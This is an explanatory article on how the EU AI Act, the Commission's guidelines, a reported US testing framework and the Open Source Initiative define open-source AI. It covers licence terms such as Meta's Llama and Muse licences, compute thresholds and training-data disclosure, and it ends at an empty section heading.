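# What counts as open-source AI when regulation exempts it

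## What the exemptions give, and why the definition matters

Open-source AI is AI that its developers publish on terms that let anyone use, study, change and share it. The idea comes from software, where "open source" has had a fairly stable meaning since 1998, when the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, adopted the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria for software licences. The term is less stable in AI, where developers use it for models under very different licences, including models whose training data nobody outside the company has seen.

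The definition of open-source AI mattered little except for reputation until the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act imposes duties on companies that put AI models on the European market, but it exempts open-source models from some of them. Whoever defines "open source" therefore helps decide who has to comply with those duties.

### What a developer releases

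A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions are good. The architecture specifies how many layers the function has, how large they are and how they connect, and the weights can't be used without it. Inference code is the program that loads the weights and runs the model on a user's text. Training code is the program that adjusted the weights, usually together with the scripts that collected and filtered the data. The training data is the text the model learned from, which for a large model is trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

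Weights, architecture and inference code are enough to run a model on one's own machines. They are also enough to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small amount of new data, for instance to improve its answers in Estonian. Many developers release only these components. The result is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence permits and however little the developer discloses about the data. Training code and training data matter when someone wants to rebuild the model from scratch or check whether it learned from a particular newspaper's archive.

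The free software movement, which is older than the term "open source", asks for four freedoms: to use a program for any purpose, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it, changed or unchanged. For an ordinary program, the source code and a suitable licence provide all four. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into machine code. Machine code is close to unreadable, so someone who has only that can run and copy the program but can't do much to study or modify it. The Open Source Definition roughly identifies source code as the form a programmer would use to change the program.

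It is hard to say what counts as the source of an AI model. The weights resemble machine code in that a computer produced them from other materials and nobody can read them. On that view, the source is the training data and training code, and a developer who publishes only the weights has published a finished program without its source. But people also modify a model by working on its weights. Even the original developer would normally fine-tune a large model rather than retrain it from scratch, because a full training run can cost millions of dollars, whereas compiling a program may take minutes. If "source" means the preferred form for making changes, the weights arguably qualify.

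Models released without their training data have a much weaker claim to count as open source if the freedom that matters is study. A researcher with the weights can experiment on the model and still not know what text it learned from. Open-source software provides all four freedoms together, but weights alone support them unevenly. Study suffers most without the data. Modification works fairly well, although some changes, such as removing the influence of a bad source, call for the data. Use and sharing depend on the licence once the weights are out.

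### What the AI Act takes away and what it leaves

The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A system is the finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A model is the component inside it that makes the predictions.

Article 2(12) sets out the exemption for AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the full text. The Act does not apply to AI systems under free and open-source licences unless somebody places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under Article 5 or Article 50. High-risk systems include those for sensitive fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics. Article 5 lists prohibited practices. Article 50 sets transparency duties, such as telling chatbot users that they are dealing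 with a machine and marking synthetic images.

The exemption in Article 2(12) gives very little, because it doesn't cover prohibited practices, high-risk uses or systems under Article 50, which is where the Act places nearly all of its duties on systems. For example, a free and open-source program that sorts holiday photographs falls outside the Act, but this spares its makers little more than the Article 4 duty to support the AI literacy of their staff. If they offered a program for sorting job applications instead, the licence would not exempt it, because that use is high-risk.

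The exemption for general-purpose AI models is narrower on paper but more valuable. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and large language models are the standard example. Under the working test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

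Article 53(2) lifts two documentation duties from the providers of open-source models, and Article 54(6) lifts the duty to appoint a representative in the Union. The conditions are the same for both:

- The licence must be free and open-source, and must allow access, use, modification and distribution. (On the Commission's reading the provider must not charge for the model either.)
- The provider must make the parameters public, including the weights, along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model.
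- The model must not present systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Qualifying open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream providers, Article 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
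| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative, for providers outside the EU, Article 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity, Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

How much work this saves depends on what the documents contain, which the European Commission sets out in its questions and answers on the guidelines. The file for the authorities covers the model's architecture, training process, training and testing data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider must keep it current and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, on request. Downstream providers, which are companies that build the model into their own products, receive a separate set of documents without having to ask. These cover the tasks the model suits, its technical specifications, what is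 needed to integrate it, and the type and provenance of its data.

An open-source provider has already published part of this documentation, since the exemption requires information on architecture and usage. It does not have to describe the training process, report energy figures, give details of the data, or keep two files up to date. That work is probably a minor expense for a company the size of Meta or Alibaba, but it may not be for a university group or a start-up. A group or start-up based outside Europe also saves the cost of a representative.

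Most people who adapt someone else's open model don't have these duties in the first place. On the Commission's reading, they become providers only if their modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Even then, they only need to document the modification.

### Why the exemption exists and where it ends

Recital 102 in the Act's preamble gives two reasons for the exemption. The first is that open-source software and data, including models, can contribute to research and innovation and help the EU economy grow. The second is that a general-purpose model under an open licence should count as highly transparent if its parameters, architecture and usage information are public.

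The transparency argument explains why these particular duties fall away. They exist to inform authorities and customers, and publication is supposed to do that already. But it does so only in part, because weights reveal little about the data used to train them. According to recital 104, an open release does not necessarily disclose much about the training data or how the provider complied with copyright law. For this reason, the Act keeps the copyright policy and training summary requirements for all providers.

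Recital 104 holds that transparency and an open licence are not a sufficient reason to excuse the provider of a model with systemic risk from its obligations. The provider has to test the model, including by deliberately attacking it to see how it fails. It also has to assess and reduce risks at the level of the whole Union, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft. Protecting the weights from theft makes sense before release, but less so once anyone may download them. Publishing the weights meets none of these obligations and may make some of them harder to meet. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) points out that a powerful open model is difficult to recall after release, and that its users can modify or remove its safeguards.

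The Act is stricter here than its own reasoning requires. Open models above the systemic-risk threshold must also meet the ordinary documentation duties, even though a large open model is no less transparent than a small one.

The line itself is a number. The Act presumes systemic risk when the cumulative computation used for training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. This quantity, as the Commission's guidelines note, is typically proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples. The usual estimate for a language model is

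C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it.

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 in three sizes, all trained on about 15 trillion tokens. For the smallest, the estimated training compute is 6 × (8 × 10^9 parameters) × (15 × 10^12 tokens) = 7.2 × 10^23 floating-point operations.

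| Llama 3.1 | Estimated operations | Share of the 10^25 threshold | Could the open-source exemption apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% | Yes, if the licence qualifies |
| 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | Yes, if the licence qualifies |
| 405 billion parameters | 3.6 × 10^25 | 365% | No |

All three are above 10^23, so all three look like general-purpose models. Whether Meta's licence is open source in the Act's sense is disputed, and the answer matters a good deal for the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions. It doesn't matter for the 405 billion version, because the presumption of systemic risk would rule out the exemption even if Meta had published all its code and training data on the most generous terms.

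The 70-billion-parameter version is also close to the threshold, and would have crossed it if trained on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. At 15 trillion tokens, the limit is about 111 billion parameters. This estimate is rough because it leaves out later rounds of training, which add to the cumulative total. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, N should count only the weights in use, so a model with a very large total number of weights can still fall under the threshold.

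A provider can contest the presumption in its notification to the Commission, by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The notification is due within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model loses its systemic-risk status and the open-source exemption should be available again. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk, which ends any exemption the provider was relying on.

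### What has applied since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office offered to work with providers and the Commission did not impose fines. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

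Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the cap is €3 billion. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. If a provider skips the documentation because it believes its licence is open source, its risk of a fine therefore depends on how defensible that belief looks.

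Shortly before enforcement began, the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It seems to have left the open-source exemptions unchanged. The Commission's November 2025 proposal, in the copy published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, keeps the wording of Article 2(12). Another law firm's summary of the main changes in the final law, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), lists no changes to the exemptions for systems or models.

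The Omnibus does change the rules around Article 2(12). It adds two prohibited practices to Article 5, concerning non-consensual sexual deepfakes of real people and child sexual abuse material. An open licence does not exempt a system from either ban. The Omnibus also postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products, as Cuatrecasas explains. The same delay applies to open-source high-risk systems.

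### The American framework of August 2026

In the United States, the question of exempting open models came up over a voluntary framework, called for by an executive order in early June 2026, under which the government would examine advanced models before their release. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that by 3 August the administration had settled the details of tests that measure how well the most advanced American models can hack. Officials went through the framework with selected companies the next day but did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings.

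According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. The government reviews the model for 30 days, during which the developer limits its own employees' access to it. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should count as restricting them after release. Three people familiar with the policy gave POLITICO the same account of the exemption. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, describe it as covering "open-source or open-weight models", as if the two were one category.

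The American exemption, as reported, depends on whether people can download a model's weights and where its developer comes from, not on the licence or disclosure of the training data. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, explains that open-weight models have public weights but need not come with their training data, complete code or training process. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the exemption is for American companies, and Xinhua reports that only closed American models are candidates for testing.

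Chinese open models also fall outside the tests, but for a different reason. The framework relies on companies that want good relations with the US government. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was "never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese models. Restrictions on those models would have to come through trade controls or procurement rules. Some experts Axios spoke to thought exempting open models could help Chinese developers, who make many of the best of them.

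The exemption looked uncertain from the start. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies at the same meeting that they might add open-weight models later. By 13 August, the White House was preparing to include open models once they reach the frontier of capability, according to PYMNTS, which was relaying a WIRED report. More than 25 organisations then asked for the framework's text. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, so many of those who benefit from the exemption could not read it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

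As first reported, the American exemption covers roughly the models that the European one excludes. It makes no difference to small open models, because the tests are only for the most capable models. In Europe, small open models can be exempt from documentation duties if their licences qualify. Open-weight models at the frontier get no exemption in Europe under any licence, but in the United States they would have been exempt from the tests even under a licence that no open-source organisation would accept. The change that PYMNTS describes would remove that advantage and bring the American limit closer to the European one.

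## Which licence terms disqualify a model

The European exemption depends first on the licence, and most of the argument over licences has been about Meta's. Starting with Llama 2 in July 2023, Meta released its Llama models under its own terms and called the models open source. The Open Source Initiative objected immediately, citing two of the ten criteria in its Open Source Definition. A licence must not discriminate against any person or group (criterion 5) or restrict anyone from using the program in a specific field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research (criterion 6).

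Neither criterion has exceptions. A licence that excludes a single company fails criterion 5, and one that bans only nerve-gas research fails criterion 6. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* argues that the criteria are this strict because nobody can know in advance what a ban will prevent. The Linux kernel became popular in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets because its licence ruled out none of these uses. An open licence also lets developers decide how to use the technology without asking anyone.

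### The Llama licences clause by clause

Meta's best-known condition requires a company whose products have more than 700 million monthly active users to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. The count covers the calendar month before a Llama version is released, so a start-up that passes the threshold later does not need a separate licence for that version, though it would face a new count with the next one. Very few companies are that big, and several of them compete with Meta. The condition still discriminates against a group, so the licence fails criterion 5.

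Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using Llama's outputs this way for other language models. ConductAtlas' *llama community license agreement*, a machine-written summary of the Llama 3 terms, describes this as a ban on improving competing models. The ban restricted a field of endeavour, building rival models, until Meta dropped it with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Developers may now train any model on Llama's outputs, but if they distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama". Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* keeps this condition.

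Criteria 5 and 6 don't clearly cover the rule that a model's name must begin with "Llama", but the rule is odd. It applies even to a model that contains none of Llama's weights and used Llama's answers as only part of its training data. If a second company adopted the same rule for its own name, a model trained on both companies' outputs couldn't follow both rules, since a name can only begin with one word.

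Every version also comes with an acceptable-use policy, which lists things licensees must not do with the model. Criterion 6 does not allow such a list. The Open Source Initiative particularly objected to the bans on uses involving controlled substances and critical infrastructure, because some of those uses might greatly benefit society. It even objected to the rule that users must follow the law, arguing that laws differ between places and may be unjust.

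Llama 4's policy, reproduced in the licence database ScanCode LicenseDB, adds a restriction on people and companies based in the European Union. Meta does not grant the licence's basic rights over Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. All the models Meta released as Llama 4 are multimodal, so in practice the clause covers the whole family. It does not affect end users of a product or service that incorporates such a model. A bank based in Frankfurt therefore can't fine-tune the model on its own servers, but its staff may use an American chatbot that runs on it. For individuals, the restriction depends on domicile rather than nationality, so a French developer living in Montreal keeps the rights. An American company with a branch in Dublin also keeps them.

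Llama 3.2's restriction on users in the European Union clearly breaches criterion 5, though critics have overstated its scope. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, which is about the Llama 3 series, describes the licence as excluding anyone in the European Union from using the model. But Europeans could still license the text-only sizes of Llama 3.2, the version that introduced the restriction.

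### Meta's defence and the reply

Meta's fullest case for the open-source label is *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published alongside Llama 3.1. He expected AI to develop as operating systems had, with an open product (Linux) overtaking closed ones because so many people could improve it. He also argued that developers need to fine-tune models on their own data, and to run them without sending that data to a supplier or depending on a supplier's prices. When the Open Source Initiative published its separate definition for AI in October 2024, Meta rejected it, saying that no single definition of open-source AI exists and that definitions written for software don't capture the complexity of current models.

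The objection to Llama doesn't depend on what counts as the source of a model, which really is unclear. A licence for a word processor or a model can exclude large companies or ban military use, and software developers settled long ago that such a licence isn't open source. The Open Source Initiative likewise says that nobody needs the new AI definition to see that the Llama 3 licences fail. It cites the Free Software Foundation, which had found that the Llama 3.1 licence denies users the freedom to run the model for whatever purpose they choose.

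Zuckerberg's letter is more convincing about Llama's benefits than about calling it open source. Most developers do get the benefits it promises, because most are small, outside Europe and not planning any use the licence bans. The Open Source Initiative objects that Meta confuses open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions", though it doesn't dispute Meta's wish to keep competitors from using the models.

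On 10 April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to clarify that models with such restrictions cannot count as open source under the AI Act. Their letter is on the Open Source Initiative's website as *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025). Eighteen of them were Social Democrats, but the signatories ranged from the Left to the centre-right. They included Brando Benifei, one of the two members who had steered the Act through Parliament.

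The members described the exemption as one for systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share "without restrictions on user or use case". Llama's licences would plainly fail that test, but the Act doesn't contain those words, and its conditions for the exemption don't mention restrictions on users or use cases. The letter also accuses Meta of prohibiting the use of Llama to train other AI systems, but Meta had replaced that ban with the naming rule nine months earlier. And it says, imprecisely, that anyone who builds a highly successful system on Llama must negotiate a special licence, although the licences count users as of the release date. The main complaint still holds, because the size limit and the banned uses remained.

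Meta was already calling Llama open source in July 2023, before lawmakers agreed on the exemption for general-purpose models that December. The only exemption under discussion in July was in Parliament's negotiating position, which expressly left out foundation models such as Llama. This timing makes it less likely that Meta first adopted the label to gain the exemption, as some people suspect. Neither the members' letter nor the Open Source Initiative's two statements cite a case of Meta invoking the exemption.

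The licence terms also suggest that Meta did not badly want a European exemption for its open models, since it refused to license them to Europeans. It had little to gain, because the largest Llama 3.1 model was too big to qualify and exempting the others would have saved Meta only some paperwork. The exemption may have become one more reason to keep the open-source label, which Meta already liked for reputational reasons.

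### The Commission's test

The European Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, three months after the letter. It is hard to tell whether the letter influenced them, because a public consultation took place in between. The Commission didn't adopt the Open Source Definition or any other outside standard. It took four rights from the Act, and a licence that lacks any of them is not free and open-source:

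- **Access.** Anyone interested can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. The provider may verify users for safety or security reasons, but may not unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country of origin.
- **Use.** The provider will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict the use of the model or to charge for it.
- **Modification.** Anyone may alter the model freely.
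- **Distribution.** Users may pass the model on, subject to limited conditions such as crediting its authors. They may even release a modified version under a closed licence, unless the original licence requires them to share it on the same terms.

The Commission's guidelines give four examples of terms that disqualify a licence: a limit to non-commercial or research use, a ban on distributing the model or its components, a requirement that users above a certain scale get an additional licence, and a requirement for separate commercial licences for specific use cases. The example about scale refers to monthly active users, the measure used in Llama's licences, though the guidelines don't name Meta there.

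| Term in the Llama licences | Criteria 5 and 6 | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Separate licence above 700 million monthly users | Fails 5 | Fails, as a user-scale threshold |
| No training of other language models on outputs (Llama 2 and 3) | Fails 6 | Fails, as a restriction on use |
| "Llama" at the start of the names of models trained on outputs (from Llama 3.1) | Not clearly covered | Unclear, since it goes beyond ordinary attribution |
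| Acceptable-use policy | Fails 6 | Depends on each ban |
| No rights for EU licensees over multimodal models (Llama 3.2 and 4) | Fails 5 | Fails, since access is not open to anyone |

Even with the right licence terms, a model does not qualify for the exemption if its provider makes money from access to it. Besides a plain price, the European Commission counts dual licensing as monetisation, where academics use the model free of charge but businesses pay, or everyone pays above a certain scale. It also counts compulsory support or maintenance, and offering the model only on the provider's own website while charging for access or showing paid advertisements there.

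Collecting personal data also counts as monetisation, unless the purpose is strictly security and the provider gains nothing commercially. A provider whose download form asks for a name and an email address could therefore lose the exemption if its sales team gets the addresses. Providers can still offer optional extras, including paid support, plug-ins and premium versions with more features. Transactions between microenterprises don't count as monetisation.

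The Commission is stricter about charging money than the Open Source Initiative. The Open Source Definition allows a developer to sell copies of a program, provided that buyers may pass them on for free. A model sold this way could meet the Definition and still fall outside the European exemption.

The last condition is that what the provider publishes must be clear enough for others to use, modify and distribute the model. Usage information must cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a product. The provider doesn't have to publish its training code or training data to qualify.

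### Safety restrictions and RAIL licences

The European Commission's text is least clear about bans on dangerous uses. Paragraph 80 allows no restrictions on use except those that ensure attribution and sharing on the same or comparable terms. Paragraph 84 similarly requires that the licence generally permit use for any purpose, but it lets licensors add specific safety terms that reasonably restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that don't unfairly target particular groups.

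Paragraphs 80 and 84 of the Commission's guidelines cannot both be applied literally. Paragraph 80 excludes a ban on designing weapons with a model, because the ban concerns neither attribution nor sharing terms, yet paragraph 84 seems to allow just this kind of term. The natural solution is to read paragraph 84 as an exception to paragraph 80, since otherwise it would have no effect. But the exception has no obvious basis in the Act, whose preamble states only that users should be able to "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" the model. The Court of Justice could decide that the Commission has been too generous. Until it does, a provider that relies on paragraph 84 probably faces little risk of a fine, because the Commission would have to show that following its own guidelines was negligent.

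Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) show the practical effect most clearly. They give users broad rights but forbid a list of uses. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under one in 2022. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on about 366 billion tokens, which works out to 3.9 × 10^23 training operations by the usual formula. That is above the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models and far below its threshold for systemic risk.

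BLOOM's licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model free of charge, for business as well as research. But it forbids some uses, including exploiting minors, making fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights, predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and giving medical advice. Anyone who distributes the model must pass on these restrictions.

A licence that bans using the model for crime prediction or medicine fails the Open Source Definition, because each ban restricts a field of endeavour. It might well pass under the Commission's guidelines. If it has no user threshold, no fee and no separate terms for businesses, the result depends on whether the bans meet the conditions in paragraph 84. The ban on crime prediction probably meets them, since it protects fundamental rights and the AI Act itself prohibits some forms of the practice. The medical ban is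 more doubtful. It is hard to call proportionate, because it would stop a hospital from deploying a carefully tested tool as well as a quack from selling an untested one.

A single disproportionate ban might disqualify the whole licence. A RAIL licence with a shorter, more precise list of bans would be safer, and a model under it could qualify for the European exemption even though the Open Source Initiative would not call it open source.

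### Two Meta models from 2026

Meta has since stopped using the Llama terms for its new models. On 15 October 2026 it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them on each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls the model open-weight and never open source. The announcement says the new Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

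Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that developers can adapt Muse Spark Open or ship it inside their own software for free. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue exceeds $20 million over a 12-month period. Products built on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", and the licence forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

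These terms breach two criteria of the Open Source Definition. The hosting rule breaches criterion 5 because it treats larger hosting companies differently from everyone else, and the two bans breach criterion 6. The hosting rule affects fewer kinds of business than Llama's size limit did, but it applies to much smaller companies. It concerns companies like Together AI, Fireworks AI and Nebius, Meta launch partners whose business is running models for customers.

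The licence also fails the Commission's test, because the hosting rule requires a separate commercial licence for a specific use case. If Meta charges for that licence, the arrangement also looks like dual licensing with payment above a certain scale, which counts as monetisation. The labelling requirement is probably acceptable as attribution. The ban on use in critical infrastructure would be hard to defend as proportionate, since the AI Act treats AI safety components in such infrastructure as high-risk but lawful. None of these terms matter if the model presents systemic risk. With 42 billion active parameters, it would cross the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations at about 40 trillion training tokens, which a large developer could reach.

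Meta adopted the more modest label after the Commission had ruled out licence terms like Llama's. The timing is consistent with the exemption having been a reason for the old label, but Meta might also have changed it because it was tired of arguing with the Open Source Initiative.

In August 2026 Meta released a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that it carries the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that the Open Source Initiative approved long ago. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, modify and distribute the material for any purpose, including commercial ones. Those who pass it on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence sets no user thresholds and forbids no uses, so it meets criteria 5 and 6 and the Commission's conditions on the licence. A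 Hugging Face user, arpecious, has already published a model under a new name, *Optime 30B*, with Muse Glimmer's description attached, which Llama's naming rule would not have allowed.

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, so by the usual formula it would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the systemic-risk threshold. That makes it a plausible candidate for the exemption. However, Baseten, which hosts models, describes the permissions as subject to Muse Glimmer's "terms and usage policy". If the policy covers only hosted versions, it doesn't affect people who download the weights. If Meta also binds those people to a list of forbidden uses on top of Apache 2.0, the model fails criterion 6, and its European exemption depends on paragraph 84.

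## How much of the training data must be disclosed

An approved licence such as Apache 2.0 sets out what people may do with a model's weights, but it doesn't oblige the developer to publish anything else. The Open Source Initiative's separate Open Source AI Definition (version 1.0, October 2024) requires the developer to release its training code and describe its training data in detail. The developer may withhold the data itself, and most criticism of the definition is about that.

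### What the definition requires

The Open Source Initiative starts from the four freedoms and makes them depend on access to the "preferred form" for modifying the system, which is the Open Source Definition's phrase for source code. For a machine-learning system, the preferred form has three parts:

- Data information: a complete description of all the training data, covering its origin and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all data that is publicly available or that third parties supply, and where to get it, even for a fee.
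- Code: the full source code for processing the data and for training and running the system, under an approved licence.
- Parameters: the weights and other learned settings, under terms that preserve the four freedoms.

The same requirements apply to model weights published on their own. To call them open source, the developer must also release the code used to produce them and information about their training data.

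The data information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative defines a skilled person as anyone with the current knowledge, experience and competence for the job, but it doesn't say what makes two systems substantially equivalent. The phrase can't mean identical weights, because even the original developer would struggle to produce those twice. In the Initiative's forum thread *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*, a contributor points out that hardware errors leave random corruption in every large training run. Similar test scores might be enough, though two models with equal scores can have quite different biases. Nobody has to test equivalence by rebuilding the system, which would be expensive, so in practice people judge the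 documents.

The Open Source Initiative's answers to questions about its definition of open-source AI are stricter than the definition itself. They sort training data into four classes. Open data, which anyone may copy and reshare, "must be shared". Developers must say where to find public data, which anyone can inspect while it stays online, and obtainable data, which others may have to buy. Developers must describe unshareable data, such as patient records, well enough for a hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

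The text of the definition does not require developers to share any data. A company that writes a million maths exercises to train its model could apparently withhold the exercises and publish only a description of them, even if neither privacy nor copyright prevented it from publishing them.

### How the Initiative drafted it, and which models passed

The Open Source Initiative began work on its definition of open-source AI in 2022 and at first planned to finish in 2025. Its partners thought that was too slow. They feared that "open source AI" would lose its meaning, or that EU regulators would write their own definition first. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024 and required that the definition come with examples of existing systems that met it.

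In February 2024, more than 50 volunteers from about 30 countries, working in four groups, examined Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and OpenCV (a computer-vision project) and voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share a system. They rated training code and parameters "required" and training datasets only "maybe required". The organisers set the cutoff above the datasets, so the data would not be required. They describe this cutoff as arbitrary, a way to test whether such a definition would admit Pythia but exclude Llama, Grok and Phi.

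Volunteers then reviewed 13 systems, using drafts of the definition. Most couldn't finish, because they couldn't find the necessary documentation.

| Result | Models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder, T5 | Components and terms met the draft |
| Would probably pass under other terms | BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon | Licence or other legal terms |
| Failed | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral | Missing components, unsuitable terms, or both |

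Mixtral failed even though it was released under Apache 2.0, which shows that the definition requires more than an open licence. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written while the reviews were under way, the Open Source Initiative said that Grok, Llama and Mistral's models would fail under any licence because they lacked data information. It then said the same of Falcon, but the final report says Falcon needs only new legal terms. The Initiative says these results are not certifications, and it doesn't plan to review individual systems in future.

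The reviews are fairly weak evidence that a definition need not require developers to release their training data. They showed that the rule sorted well-known models roughly as the organisers had hoped, but not that people can study and modify the models that passed. They also did not test the case the Initiative relies on most, a medical model trained on records nobody may publish. The five models that passed are general language and coding models, and at least two, Pythia and OLMo, were trained on datasets their developers released.

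Bradley Kuhn, policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, thinks the Initiative should have waited. He writes in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (2024) that the official definition now differs significantly from what most software freedom advocates believe. According to the Conservancy's summary (2024), he accepts the text as initial recommendations, but not yet as a definition. His complaint seems reasonable, since the board wanted passing examples by a fixed date.

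### The argument for requiring the data

The argument for a stricter rule is that a model released without its training data isn't open source, because people can't properly study or modify a system without the preferred form for modifying it, and the training data is part of that form.

Hardly anyone in this debate rejects the definition's premise about the preferred form for *modifying* a system, but the definition also relies on that form for studying the system. Stefano Maffulli, then executive director of the Open Source Initiative, told a conference in September 2024 that data is essential for understanding and studying a system but isn't the preferred form for changing it. A forum thread, *OSAID RC1 still mentions the freedom to study*, quotes him and asks how the definition can guarantee the freedom to study while allowing data that nobody can study.

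Maffulli's concession gives critics a shorter argument. If study is one of the four freedoms and the data is essential to it, then open-source AI requires the data, regardless of what developers prefer to work with when they make changes. A participant in another thread, *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, argued this explicitly. The Initiative answers that a detailed description lets people understand a system's biases. That is enough for some questions, such as how much of the text is in Estonian, but not for questions about particular documents.

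Whether training data belongs to the preferred form for *modification* is harder to settle. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, says that a neural network's training data is its source code, because the data is how the model "gets programmed". The Initiative rejects the comparison. People write and read the Linux kernel's source code and can reliably rebuild the program from it, whereas a model acquires its behaviour through training that even its creators find hard to repeat.

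The Initiative also says that practitioners don't necessarily use the original data when they modify a trained model. In *Takeaways from the “Defining Open AI” community workshop*, it reports that participants at one of its workshops rejected the comparison with machine code, arguing that people can fine-tune and retrain a model without the original dataset if they have the other elements.

If fine-tuning is the modification that counts, though, the definition requires too much. Someone who wants to fine-tune a model rarely needs the program that filtered the original web pages, or a list of where the pages came from. These help people who want to retrain the model, perhaps without certain sources, but those people would plainly prefer the data itself. The Initiative does have retraining in mind, since it says that data information lets others remove the non-public data and train a new version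 on public data alone. Its position is therefore a somewhat awkward compromise between requiring only the weights and requiring the data.

The Free Software Foundation, the organisation behind the four freedoms, takes the strict view, though it doesn't call data "source code". In slides for its talk at FOSDEM, a developers' conference, it says that the non-software parts of a machine-learning system have no equivalent of source code, much as the Initiative does. But in April 2026 Slashdot quoted the foundation's licensing manager as saying that users need "complete training inputs", among other things, to control their own computing. According to a forum member's summary in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, the foundation won't call a model free if its training data is nonfree.

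### What the legal obstacles prove

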